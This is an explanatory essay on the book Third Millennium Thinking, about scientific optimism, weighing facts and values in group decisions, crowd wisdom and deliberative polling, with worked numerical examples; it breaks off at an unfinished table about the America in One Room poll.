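# Saul Perlmutter's Third Millennium Thinking on collective decisions, deliberation and trust

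## The book, its authors and the idea of scientific optimism

*Third Millennium Thinking: Creating Sense in a World of Nonsense* (2024) is a book on reasoning and decision-making by the physicist Saul Perlmutter, the philosopher John Campbell and the psychologist Robert MacCoun. They hold that scientists have developed habits for catching their own mistakes and working with people who disagree with them, and that anyone can learn to use these habits outside the laboratory. Much of the book is about how individuals can judge claims such as those in a medical study or a news report. The rest is about how groups can pool their judgments, make decisions when their members want different things, and work out which experts to trust. The discussion of groups rests on what the authors call scientific optimism, the working assumption that a problem has a solution, combined with scepticism about any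 particular answer.

Perlmutter, who started the project, teaches physics at the University of California, Berkeley, and shared the 2011 Nobel Prize for discovering that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Campbell, also at Berkeley, works on the theory of meaning, metaphysics and the philosophy of psychology, according to Stanford Law School's *Thinking Our Way Through the Third Millennium*. In McKinsey's *How scientific thinking can help us tackle our toughest societal problems*, MacCoun explained that a political question drew Campbell in: why should anyone in a democracy give a scientist's word extra weight, and how can people do so and still make their own decisions?

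MacCoun is a social psychologist who now teaches law at Stanford. He had spent years on the research behind two bitter American arguments, over legalising drugs and over letting gay and lesbian people serve openly in the armed forces. He wanted to be an "honest broker" who told both camps what researchers did and did not know, but he found people picking out the evidence that suited their side.

### From the debt ceiling to a book

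In 2011, American politicians were fighting over whether to raise the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Perlmutter thought they were going about it badly. In Scientific American's *Can Scientific Thinking Save the World?*, a joint interview with the three authors, he contrasted the political argument with his lunch conversations with scientists at his laboratory. He put it more sharply to Kiran, Qian and Krishnapura (2022), in *Science and Society*, saying that people were treating practical issues as if they were religious debates.

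In *This Is Also a Time of Great Possibility and Great Capability*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Perlmutter said that no science course he had taken taught the lunch-table style. Young scientists picked it up from older ones as doctoral students and postdocs. Perlmutter wanted to write it down and teach it. He knew that physics faculty meetings are no more rational than any others, so he looked for colleagues in psychology and philosophy. He put up a small sign asking people whether they were embarrassed watching their society make decisions, and inviting them to help invent a course and save the world.

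The group met on Friday afternoons for nine months and developed 23 ideas and ways to teach them through experience. Berkeley had announced a series of cross-departmental "Big Ideas" courses, and "Sense and Sensibility and Science" became one of them. Perlmutter dates the course to 2014; a San Francisco Chronicle report, reposted by UCLA Faculty Association's *Balanced Approach* (2026), implies 2013. Three people teach it each time, one from the natural sciences, one from the social sciences and one from the humanities. Harvard and the University of Chicago now offer versions, and there is also a high-school curriculum. The three authors spent five years turning the material into a book.

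The comparison that started all this, between scientists at lunch and politicians in a debt-ceiling fight, is loose, because only the politicians have voters to face and something to bargain away. Perlmutter told Scientific American that the difference was in the style of thinking, not the politics. Later in the interview, though, he described leaders who have got themselves into a position where they cannot even say in public what they believe. If that is right, better habits of thought would give them only limited help.

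The book, by Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun, has eighteen chapters in five parts, according to the contents page of the 2025 Brazilian edition, *O Pensamento do Terceiro Milênio*. Part 1 is about getting a grip on reality, Part 2 about uncertainty, Part 3 about a "radically positive stance", Part 4 about how people and whole fields of science go wrong, and Part 5 about joining forces. The social argument begins in chapter 10, "Scientific Optimism", and resumes in Part 5 with chapters 15, "The Wisdom and the Madness of Crowds", 16, "Weaving Facts and Values", 17, "The Deliberative Challenge", and 18, on rebuilding trust. (The English titles come from the book's website.) In the Brazilian edition, Part 5 fills 64 of the 300 pages of main text, and chapter 10 only ten. MacCoun nonetheless told McKinsey that "habits of community", the shared practices by which people who disagree catch one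 another's errors, matter as much as the habits of individual minds.

### What "third millennium thinking" means

The authors leave the title phrase for their last chapter. When MacCoun explained it to Scientific American, he conceded that science has at times served those in power, and that some scientists have used undeserved authority to advance their own projects and political views. Sometimes research itself goes bad. He thinks people who have become disenchanted with science have a point.

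His hope rests on science's capacity to correct itself and on changes he sees in how research is done. It is becoming less hierarchical, and more of it is done by teams that cross disciplines. Scientists increasingly publish their data and methods so that outsiders can check them, and members of the public take part in citizen-science projects. MacCoun also hopes that scientists are growing humbler. In his view, a doctorate does not settle a divisive policy question, because scientists' authority comes from their method, not their credentials, and ordinary people should help deliberate on such questions. Campbell, with the pandemic in mind, added that people tend either to see scientists as bossing them about or to give up and believe whatever scientists tell them. He wants science to add to citizens' power to decide.

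The phrase covers both a way of thinking and a reform of an institution. The authors have reason to want both, since a citizen who learns to ask for evidence needs scientists who will show it. But either can happen without the other. A reader can start attaching probabilities to opinions tomorrow, whereas opening up data and sharing authority depend on journals, universities and governments, and a book addressed to individuals has little influence over those.

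### Scepticism joined to optimism

Writers on the book have described versions of scientific optimism that differ considerably in strength. The mildest is in Lawrence Hall of Science's high-school curriculum, *Science Is a Human Endeavor* (2026), which defines it as the belief that persistence and iteration on a scientific problem "will eventually lead to insights". On that definition, people who persist are sure to learn something but may not solve the problem. MacCoun goes further, telling McKinsey that if there is a problem, there must be a solution out there, and "we're determined to find it". Goduti (2024), in *A Healthy Dose of Scientific Optimism*, a short notice for school leaders, describes it as the belief that enough effort and time will solve any problem.

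Goduti's version is false as a statement of fact. Mathematicians have proved, for instance, that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler will divide every angle into three equal parts. MacCoun's "must," taken literally, comes close to the same mistake. It makes more sense as advice to treat a problem as solvable while working on it and to keep checking. Perlmutter says the culture of science encourages people to check whether a problem is solvable in principle and whether they are getting closer to solving it. If the answer to either question is clearly no, that is a reason to stop.

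The optimism also comes with a partner. MacCoun credits Perlmutter with the observation that scientists tend to be both sceptical and optimistic, a mixture that he thinks society at large does little to cultivate. Across the two interviews he described all four ways of combining the attitudes:

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptical** | The scientist's stance | Cynicism |
| **Gullible** | Wishful thinking | Conspiracy thinking |

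Cynics doubt every claim and expect nothing to work, which MacCoun says is an easy way to look clever online. Wishful thinkers describe a world without problems, so they have no reason to look for a remedy. Gullible pessimists expect the worst and will believe a story that confirms it. Scientists, in MacCoun's picture, sit around the table trying to solve a problem when others would be complaining about how terrible it is.

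MacCoun offered this as a sketch, without measurements, and it has a weakness. It treats people as sceptical or gullible about everything, when a believer in a conspiracy may doubt every official account and accept the unofficial ones without question. MacCoun has admitted to a milder form of this uneven scepticism. He had written a review concluding that removing criminal penalties for drugs did not lead to more use. He then found that drug-related deaths in Italy fell after the state brought penalties back in 1990 and rose after it dropped them in 1993. He went on to check Spain and Germany only because he disliked this finding. Spain had decriminalised and never reversed course, while Germany had not decriminalised at all in those years. Deaths followed the same pattern in all three countries, so the penalties probably had nothing to do with it. His original view survived, but he would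 not have tested a welcome result in the same way. This is why he and his co-authors rely so heavily on other people. MacCoun says that even someone with good training in these methods makes mistakes and needs colleagues who disagree.

MacCoun says scientific optimism is not a belief that things will inevitably get better. The Lawrence Hall of Science makes a similar distinction for teachers, describing ordinary optimism as the belief that the future will turn out as one wishes. A doctor, for example, can expect an epidemic to worsen for months and still work on the assumption that a treatment exists.

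### A puzzle and a conflict

Perlmutter's own research shows scientific optimism applied to a technical problem. His team set out to measure how much gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe, and they expected to need three years. After three years they appeared to have got nowhere, although each step had taught them more about what the measurement would take. Some five or six years in, they began to have a repeatable procedure. They then spent three years or more collecting data and a final year analysing it. Results began to emerge after nine years and showed that the expansion was accelerating, the opposite of what the team had expected. They had been confident that the question had an answer, but they did not let their guess about the answer decide the result. A rival team was working on the same measurement, and each group had a strong motive to look for the other's mistakes.

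Scepticism can require scientists to retract their own findings, as an episode from Perlmutter's early career shows. He belonged to a team that announced a planet orbiting a pulsar, a collapsed star that sends out regular pulses. Amsen (2024), in *Can thinking like a scientist help us tackle societal issues?*, reports that the team returned to the observatory a year later, realised that they had measured background noise from another instrument in the building, and retracted the paper.

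Suppose a region needs a reservoir, but only two valleys could hold it and each has a village in it. MacCoun's advice for polarised disputes would be to look beyond the two positions, because often neither side is completely right and the answer is something hardly anyone had considered. Perhaps mending leaky pipes would save enough water to make the reservoir unnecessary. Assuming that a solution exists is useful here because it keeps people looking.

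But suppose that engineers have checked the pipes and everything else, and that the people of both villages want above all to stay where they are. Then one village will lose, because persistence will not turn up a site that spares both. The villagers cannot agree on whether they are getting closer, because they have no common goal. They can still look for a procedure that the losers would accept as fair. Campbell's case for talking still applies here. It offers much less than a solution, but it does not depend on optimism and is easier to defend. The alternative, he says, is to run society by coercion, which will not last, and anyone who does coerce others at least owes them an explanation.

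The debt ceiling had elements of both cases. The question of what a default would do to the economy is a puzzle, while the question of how large a government people want is closer to the two valleys.

### Chosen problems and wasted effort

Unlike governments, scientists can often choose their problems. A researcher who sees no way into a question can take up another, but a cabinet facing a drought cannot set it aside for something more promising. Scientists' feeling that problems have solutions may owe a good deal to this freedom. Perlmutter's account of the supernova work is consistent with this, since his team stuck with the project partly because they sensed it was solvable. Such accounts are also a biased sample, because researchers who spend nine years on a project that fails give fewer interviews.

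People who wrongly assume that a problem has a solution may spend years looking for it. Kiran and colleagues raised this with Johann Frick, a moral philosopher who taught the Berkeley course for a year in Campbell's place, when they asked how scientific optimism differs from naive optimism. Frick answered that one has to balance the error of persisting when the solution is out of reach against the error of giving up when it was within reach. How long to go on depends on how much the result would matter and what else one could do with the time. People tend to forget that it also depends on the value of a failed attempt to others, who learn from it and need not repeat it.

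Frick gave no formula, but a simple one captures his reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that further work succeeds, *V* the value of success, *F* the value to other people of a well-documented failure, and *C* the value of the best alternative use of the effort. Going on makes sense as long as

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*.

If *V* is 100, *F* is 5 and *C* is 10, the condition holds whenever *p* is above roughly 5 per cent, so a long shot can be well worth taking. Defensible optimism means resisting the urge to quit before anyone has made an honest estimate of *p*, without inflating *p* as a naive optimist would. Perlmutter believes that this urge is strong, and says that scientific culture allows people to stay with a problem much longer than most ordinarily would. Neither he nor Frick offered data on whether people outside science generally give up too soon.

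Frick's point about useful failures also applies poorly to politics. Other laboratories learn from a failed experiment with little harm to anyone else, whereas a failed policy hurts the people who had to live under it, and the politicians behind it have reasons to deny that it failed. MacCoun would still have governments treat policies as trials and change them quickly when they do not work.

The best answer to the charge that scientists choose problems they can solve is progress on a problem nobody chose, and Perlmutter's example is hunger. He told Issues in Science and Technology that much of the world went to bed hungry when he was a child, and that over the past fifty years the share of people who are chronically hungry has fallen to about 10 per cent, which people had never thought possible. He acknowledged a slight recent rise. The example shows that a problem that looks hopeless may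 not be. But hunger is more like the supernova puzzle than the two valleys, because hardly anyone is in favour of it, and it is unclear how much of the credit for the decline belongs to a scientific frame of mind.

Perlmutter's optimism begins as a working assumption but becomes something more like a forecast. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes a Doomsday Clock that shows the minutes to midnight, and he would like to see "minutes to noon" on the same page, because he thinks humanity is remarkably close to a world that everyone would be glad to live in. But he says people have to work well together to get there. UNSW's *Facts, Fictions and Critical Thinking* quotes him as saying that the failure to get people talking productively may be "the" problem of this generation, and that almost none of the other big problems worry him. The record on hunger and the work on supernovae bear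 only loosely on whether people can work well together, and the authors turn to other evidence for that. Perlmutter points to meetings of randomly selected citizens, who in his account talk across political lines far better than their leaders do. MacCoun cites research by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and others, which suggests that people willing to cooperate can thrive once they find one another, even if many others never join them.

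## Combining facts and values in one decision

People who are willing to cooperate may still want different things. In Chapter 16 of the book, "Weaving Facts and Values", the authors propose that a group in that situation examine facts and values separately and then join them in one decision. They argue that every decision raises questions of both kinds. Evidence can bear on questions of fact, which are about how the world is or what an action would cause. Evidence alone cannot settle questions of value, which are about what matters and how much. The authors add that experts have special authority only on the facts.

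Most people would agree that decisions need both facts and values. Campbell told Scientific American that there are questions about where you want to go as well as how to get there. Engineers might work out that a bypass would save drivers six minutes and destroy a strip of woodland, but a town can't decide from those figures alone whether six minutes are worth the trees.

Scientists have been less willing to accept the limit on their authority. In an interview with Big Think, MacCoun said late twentieth-century scientists were arrogant to treat their knowledge of the facts as enough to settle policy, when they were also bringing in their own values. Perlmutter wants good experts to work on the facts and "good public representatives" to sort out the values. The sociologist Thomas Dietz makes the same distinction in Michigan State University's *Better scientific policy decisions start with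 knowing facts from values*. He says that a scientist who calls for action on climate change because it affects what people care about is making a value claim, and has no more authority to make it than anyone else.

Campbell adds that values are as uncertain as anything else. He gives the example of George Orwell, who started out as a colonial officer but changed his mind about colonial rule after watching the hanging of a man who should not have been hanged. Campbell thinks people can teach one another in the same way. To show someone that colonialism is wrong, he suggests starting with a vivid case and, once the other person agrees that what happened was wrong, working back to general principles.

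This makes it harder to justify giving citizens the final say on values. If people can be wrong about what matters, a survey of their values may record a shared mistake. A poll of colonial officers in Orwell's day would presumably have given little weight to the wishes of the people they ruled. MacCoun gives citizens the final say because, in a free society, they have to settle their values for themselves. His argument is about who has the right to decide, so it holds even if some people are wiser about values than others. Campbell's view does imply that people should talk before anyone counts their preferences, and that those who would bear the consequences should take part in that discussion.

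MacCoun also thinks that people disagree about values less than they suppose. He told Scientific American that everyone values freedom, but people differ in how highly they rank it. Scientists can show where two values conflict and how each policy would affect both, and people can then look for a policy that eases the conflict. Perlmutter added that even one person's rankings shift with the situation. This leaves room for compromise, but it also means that people may report one set of priorities in a meeting and act on another a month later.

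### From value points to an energy plan

The high-school curriculum based on the Berkeley course, with Perlmutter as principal investigator, turns the argument into a procedure called "Weaving Facts and Values." This is the main tool of the curriculum's sixth unit, which Bellantoni, Duncan and colleagues set out in *Group Decision Making*. A group lists its options and uses evidence to estimate what each would do. The people affected say how much each kind of result matters to them. The group then multiplies each estimate by the importance given to that result and adds up the products for each option to see which best fits both the evidence and the values.

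Students practise on Vanwick, a fictional town planning to switch to renewable energy. They first sort thirteen statements into facts and values, then write their own definitions and compare them with those in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Vanwick's Energy Project*, which defines a fact as information that observation or data has verified and a value as what a person or group considers important. Some statements are hard to sort. "Most humans think human life matters more than other animals or plant life" is a fact about a value. The statement that fossil fuel emissions are harming the world could be either, because it combines a prediction with a judgment that the predicted changes are bad.

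In the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Gathering Residents' Values*, students write a survey and answer it in the role of one resident. They then divide 100 points among the town's values, giving more points to values that more residents hold and that they hold more strongly. The totals don't show how students weighed these two factors against each other, because a value that many people hold mildly can get as many points as one that a few people hold strongly.

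The points go into a computer tool. Students rate each option from 0 to 4 on how well it fulfils each value, and the program multiplies each rating by the value's points and adds the results. In a sample from Bellantoni and colleagues, the town is choosing a way to cut emissions from buildings. When cutting emissions, fairness and economy each get about a third of the points, heat pumps score 300 and doing nothing scores 132. If economy gets 80 points instead, with no change in the facts, heat pumps still score 300, but doing nothing scores 320 and wins. With those ratings, doing nothing beats heat pumps whenever economy gets more than 75 points.

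The teacher's guide stresses that the tool gives advice and does not make the decision. It also has students consider whose values are missing from the survey summary, since the program leaves those out altogether. The last exercise, the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Group Decision for Vanwick*, involves more bargaining than arithmetic. Vanwick can now supply at most 500 megawatts and expects to need 1,000 as cars and home heating go electric. Students each prepare a plan for one kind of resident, then form mixed groups, and each group has to find a single 1,000-megawatt plan that everyone accepts.

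### A worked example

In an invented example, a town is choosing between two power schemes, and specialists score each from 0 to 10, with 10 being best. Option A gets 8 for cost, 4 for reliability and 3 for its effect on the landscape. Option B gets 5, 7 and 6. One group of residents cares mostly about cost and another mostly about the landscape.

| Whose weights | Cost | Reliability | Landscape | Total for A | Total for B |
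|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **6.2** | 5.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | **6.1** |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 5.25 | **5.85** |

The first group's total for A, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. The groups accept the same facts but prefer different schemes, so more engineering studies might not resolve their disagreement. Averaging the groups' weights gives B the highest total.

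Suppose the specialists find that B will cost more than they thought and cut its cost score from 5 to 3. B's total under the averaged weights falls to 5.05, and A wins with 5.25. The new fact changes the joint decision but neither group's preference, since the first already wanted A and the second would still choose B, by 5.7 to 4.3. The calculation also shows that the town should want a careful estimate of the cost, because B loses its lead once its cost score drops below 3.5.

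People in this example could also cheat by exaggerating their weights, since averaging rewards it. If members of the first group claim to care only about cost, the averaged weights become 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, and A wins by 6.15 to 5.55 on the original scores. Asking people to explain their weights to one another may restrain them a little, but the calculation itself has no safeguard against exaggeration.

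The scores also partly reflect values. A specialist can estimate that B will cost 30 million more than A, but converting that into a three-point gap requires deciding how much 30 million matters. It would be cleaner for specialists to report consequences in ordinary units and for residents to judge how much the differences matter to them.

### The Denver bullets

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried the same division of labour on a real dispute decades before the book. Dawes recounts their 1976 study in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact, because they said the old bullets often failed to stop a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dum"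 bullets that caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it. Because people were arguing for or against particular bullets, the policymakers and ballistics experts were each doing the other's job poorly.

Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and got three criteria: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion without saying which bullet the city should buy. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion mattered, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and combined them with the ratings.

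The ratings showed that stopping power and deadliness are different things, although both sides had treated them as the same. Stopping power depends largely on how wide the entry wound is, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend on how deeply the bullet penetrates. One bullet was better at stopping people than the police's existing ammunition and less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police had asked for. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

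The result supports MacCoun's advice to look for a third possibility, but equal weighting was less neutral than it sounds. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three criteria equally put about two thirds of the weight on avoiding harm and one third on stopping power. A police chief might have objected to that. The parties probably agreed easily because the winning bullet improved on the old one in every respect, so nobody had to give anything up.

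Dawes took the case as support for his view that choosing what to measure matters more than choosing exact weights. Suppose one formula counts the first of two qualities double and another counts the second double. If the qualities are unrelated, the two formulas still give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.80. But Dawes limits the claim to qualities that do not conflict, and in political disputes they often do. If options that do well on one quality tend to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.8, the two formulas' results are uncorrelated. In Denver, the analysts ruled out every bullet for which another was better on stopping power or harm and at least as good on the other. Among the eight that remained, more stopping power meant more harm, and the choice did depend on the weights.

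Hammond and two colleagues later argued more generally, in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, that when people fail to separate fact from value, they waste knowledge they already have and quarrel unnecessarily. Denver is a good illustration, but it involved one purchase by one city, and the experts could test the options.

### How much evidence is enough

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments in their work as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk, and Heather Douglas has done much to revive the argument.

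Suppose regulators are considering whether to restrict a chemical. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, *H* the harm of leaving a dangerous chemical on sale and *R* the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting it makes sense when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *R*, regulators should act once the probability passes 10 per cent, but if the two are equal, they should wait until it passes 50 per cent. A toxicologist who announces only that the chemical is "safe" or "dangerous" has chosen a threshold, perhaps without noticing, and so has made part of a decision that belongs to the public.

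A toxicologist need not declare a chemical safe or dangerous. Perlmutter told Big Think that a scientist's job is to present a result along with everything that could be wrong with it and the probability that it is right. If toxicologists report a 20 per cent probability that the chemical is dangerous, a cautious government can use that report to restrict it, and a less cautious one can use the same report to leave it unrestricted. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) calls for a return to decision theory, the formal study of choice, in which probabilities and values enter the calculation separately.

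Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who report a probability of 20 per cent have already accepted that figure as correct, on evidence they thought sufficient. Douglas pointed to choices scientists make even earlier. In her best-known case, pathologists examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does, so the choice affects the probability that eventually reaches a regulator.

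Scientists can deal with part of this by reporting the result both ways. If the strict count gives a 12 per cent chance of danger and the generous count gives 25 per cent, a government with a threshold of 10 per cent should act on either figure, and one with a threshold of 50 per cent should act on neither. The pathologists' choice of count matters only to a government whose threshold lies between the two figures, and that government needs to know about it. But a long study involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report every combination.

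*Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* holds that unconscious influences on scientific judgment can't be removed completely. It recommends that scientists disclose their interests and that governments appoint advisers from different camps, who are more likely to notice one another's assumptions. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (Elliott, 2019) argues for giving up the ideal of value-free science altogether. It says scientists should instead make their value judgments as openly as possible, in line with social and ethical priorities, and after hearing from the people affected. This is close to MacCoun's habits of community, but it also gives the public a part in the factual work.

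*Bringing values and deliberation to science communication* (Dietz, 2013) recommends a repeated exchange between experts and citizens rather than a single hand-over. Citizens help choose what scientists study, scientists report, and the citizens' discussion raises new questions. Dietz cites a National Research Council report, which he co-edited, based on roughly 1,000 studies, practitioners' reports and theoretical analyses. It concluded that public participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions "when done well". The qualification matters because the methods vary so much that Dietz thinks an overall success rate would probably mean little.

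The inductive-risk argument refutes the idea that experts can deliver facts free of values, but experts can still follow the more modest advice to keep the two apart as far as possible and say where they mix. A citizen who hears "12 per cent, or 25 if you count the doubtful cases" still has far more say in the decision than one who hears only "dangerous".

### Values that people will not trade

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. Some people reject this for some values. Two of the Vanwick cards read "Power outages should be avoided at all costs" and "It is essential that no one's electric bill increases". Taken literally, neither can be given a score, because other values could outweigh any score.

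Better information may not resolve a disagreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes jurors who all agreed that the risks of a law allowing assisted dying mattered. They disagreed about whether anyone could manage those risks safely and how to weigh them against the needs of people the law would help. Evidence from countries with such laws could settle part of the dispute, but how jurors interpreted it would depend on which cases they already found acceptable. A juror who thinks even one wrongful death is too many could see a low rate of such deaths as proof that the law is dangerous, while another could find the same rate reassuring.

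The procedure can handle an absolute value by treating it as a limit. The group first removes every option that crosses the limit, then weighs the rest as usual. In the invented example, the second group might refuse any scheme that scores below 4 on landscape, which rules out A. But if the first group says the town cannot afford anything that scores below 6 on cost, B is ruled out too and no options remain. People also have a reason to claim that a mere preference is absolute, because the claim gives them a veto.

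Asking what it would cost to keep an absolute limit exposes some bluffs and some honest mistakes. A town that really meant to avoid power cuts at all costs would spend its school budget on spare batteries, and most people who say such things would back down when they saw the bill. Campbell hopes for this kind of revision. Other people would keep their limits even after considering the cost. Someone who would not flood a burial ground for any sum of money has understood the offer, and a larger one may only offend them.

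When limits like that conflict, the group needs another way to decide, such as a vote, or a law that protects certain things whatever the majority wants. The Vanwick students must find a plan that everyone accepts for the town to get its funding. This gives them a strong reason to compromise, but it also lets any one of them hold out. A real council would have to settle in advance what happens if someone holds out.

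## Group judgment and deliberative polling

If a council's members talk before they give their opinions, their judgment can get worse. Amsen describes an exercise from the Berkeley course that Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun recount late in the book. Students guessed how many people in their electoral district had voted for a particular candidate, and their average guess was close to the correct number. When they discussed their guesses, their estimates became less accurate.

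The accurate average is an example of the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many independent estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual ones. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes an experiment in which the correct answer was $69 and a person picked at random was off by $45 on average. Averaging two people's guesses cut the error to $35, and adding a third cut it to $30. One extra opinion helps a good deal, and each further one helps less.

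### Why discussion can spoil an average

A simple identity, which holds for any set of guesses, explains how students can lose accuracy by talking:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, so it measures how spread out they are. In an invented example, a candidate won 60 per cent of the local vote, and four students guess the figure before and after a discussion.

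| | Guesses | Average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 55, 65, 90 | 62.5 | 337.5 | 331.25 | 6.25 |
| After | 70, 72, 74, 76 | 73 | 174 | 5 | 169 |

Before the discussion, the students are off by 15 points on average, but the mean of their guesses is off by only 2.5. Then the student who guessed 90 persuades the others. Their individual guesses improve slightly, to an average error of 13 points. But they now all err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel, and the mean is also off by 13 points.

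The discussion did harm because it pulled the whole group towards one mistaken person, not simply because the students moved closer to agreement. If every student had moved halfway towards the original average, the variance would have shrunk and the average would still be 62.5. The discussion could also have helped. If the students who said 40 and 90 had moved to 50 and 70 while the other two stayed put, the average would have been exactly 60.

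### Experiments on both sides

Jan Lorenz and three colleagues published one of the best-known warnings about social influence in 2011. They asked 144 people to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) explains that participants answered over five rounds. Some saw a summary of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and others saw none. The groups that saw other people's estimates were no more accurate than those that worked alone, but their estimates drew closer together and they grew more confident without good reason. The 2014 paper calls the result surprising because earlier researchers had found that feedback improved accuracy.

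Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion with online networks of 40 people. Participants first answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing those of their contacts, while a control group revised without seeing anyone else's. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones, where a few people have most of the influence, so the student who said 90 would do the most harm at the centre of a network.

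In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network, so the same pattern of influence can make a crowd more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which draws on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, also reports that social influence made crowds less accurate in some cases.

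Some experimenters have combined discussion with averaging. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) describes a live crowd whose members answered general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* reports that 5,180 people took part, but only 280 groups, or 1,400 people, supplied full data. Each group had about a minute to discuss a question. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual answers. KRCU Public Radio (2018) reports no such gain on questions the groups had not discussed, so the discussion must have helped. Keeping the groups apart probably helped too, because one group's mistake could not spread to the rest.

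The classroom exercise is therefore a useful warning, but a teacher who ran it with small separate groups might get the opposite result.

### Reasons to talk anyway

The students were looking for a number that somebody could check, but a town deciding whether to build a bypass has no such number. It can count how many residents like the plan today, but some of them will not have heard what it costs or whose land it crosses. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If only one resident has read the report of a crack in the old bridge, a thousand opinions about its safety are of little use until that resident tells the others.

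Policy decisions usually also include some estimates. A group can protect these estimates by having members write down their figures privately before anyone speaks, then discussing why the figures differ.

Talking also helps people cooperate. Mendelberg (2002), in *The Deliberative Citizen*, reviews research on social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone loses if everyone is selfish. An analysis of more than 100 experiments found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 40 to 45 percentage points. But some researchers found that communication made cooperation less likely when the conflict was between groups.

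MacCoun advises putting people who disagree in the same group. He told McKinsey that groups find better solutions when they contain disagreement, although groups whose members already agree are tempting to set up because they run more smoothly. If no dissenter is available, he would assign someone to be devil's advocate, a role he admits nobody necessarily wants.

The error identity supports this. Suppose four students' discussion has raised their average guess to 73, and a fifth student joins and says 40. That guess is further from the truth than any of theirs, but it lowers the average to 66.4 and halves the error. A dissenter can therefore improve a group's estimate while being badly wrong. A guess of 95 would have made the estimate worse, so disagreement doesn't help if it adds to the group's existing error. The group may also not take an assigned devil's advocate seriously, because they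 know the objections are part of a role.

### How a deliberative poll works

The book's main proposal for organising such discussions is deliberative polling, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s. An ordinary poll records people's answers whether or not they have thought about the subject. For example, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a survey said AI was moving too fast. Fishkin wants to know what people would say if they had time to hear the arguments.

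*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for deliberative polling. An advisory committee with opposing views checks a briefing paper for balance and accuracy. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public before they see the paper. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. Trained moderators take each group through the arguments for and against every proposal without hinting at their own opinions. The groups agree on questions and put them to panels of competing experts. At the end, participants privately answer the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending, so that researchers can separate the effect of the event from that of the news.

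Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, usually meet over a longer period and agree on recommendations. In British Columbia's assembly, about 160 people met on successive weekends. A deliberative poll has no show of hands and does not ask for agreement, so participants face less pressure to follow the crowd. But they rate options written by others, whereas an assembly can draft its own. Publishers Weekly's review of *Third Millennium Thinking* says the book recommends a randomly selected "jury" that would solve policy issues with help from experts across the political spectrum. This description makes deliberative polling sound more decisive than it is, because a jury has to reach a verdict.

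Perlmutter's example is Texas, where the state's utility commission used deliberative polls to help choose which energy sources to invest in. He told McKinsey that the organisers held several independent events, that participants at each reached similar conclusions, and that the state ended up with a different energy mix than it might otherwise have chosen. The agreement is encouraging, since a single dominant speaker could not have swayed every event. But similar briefing papers could also produce similar conclusions, and agreement would not reveal a fault they shared.

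### America in One Room

Fishkin's best-known American test took place in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters, of whom 523 finished the weekend, and a control group of 844. Fishkin and colleagues asked both groups to rate 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties were extremely polarised on 26 of the proposals, meaning that at least 15 per cent of one party chose 0, at least 15 per cent of the other chose 10, and most of the other members with an opinion leaned towards their own party's extreme.

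Four of those proposals show how differently people could move:

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
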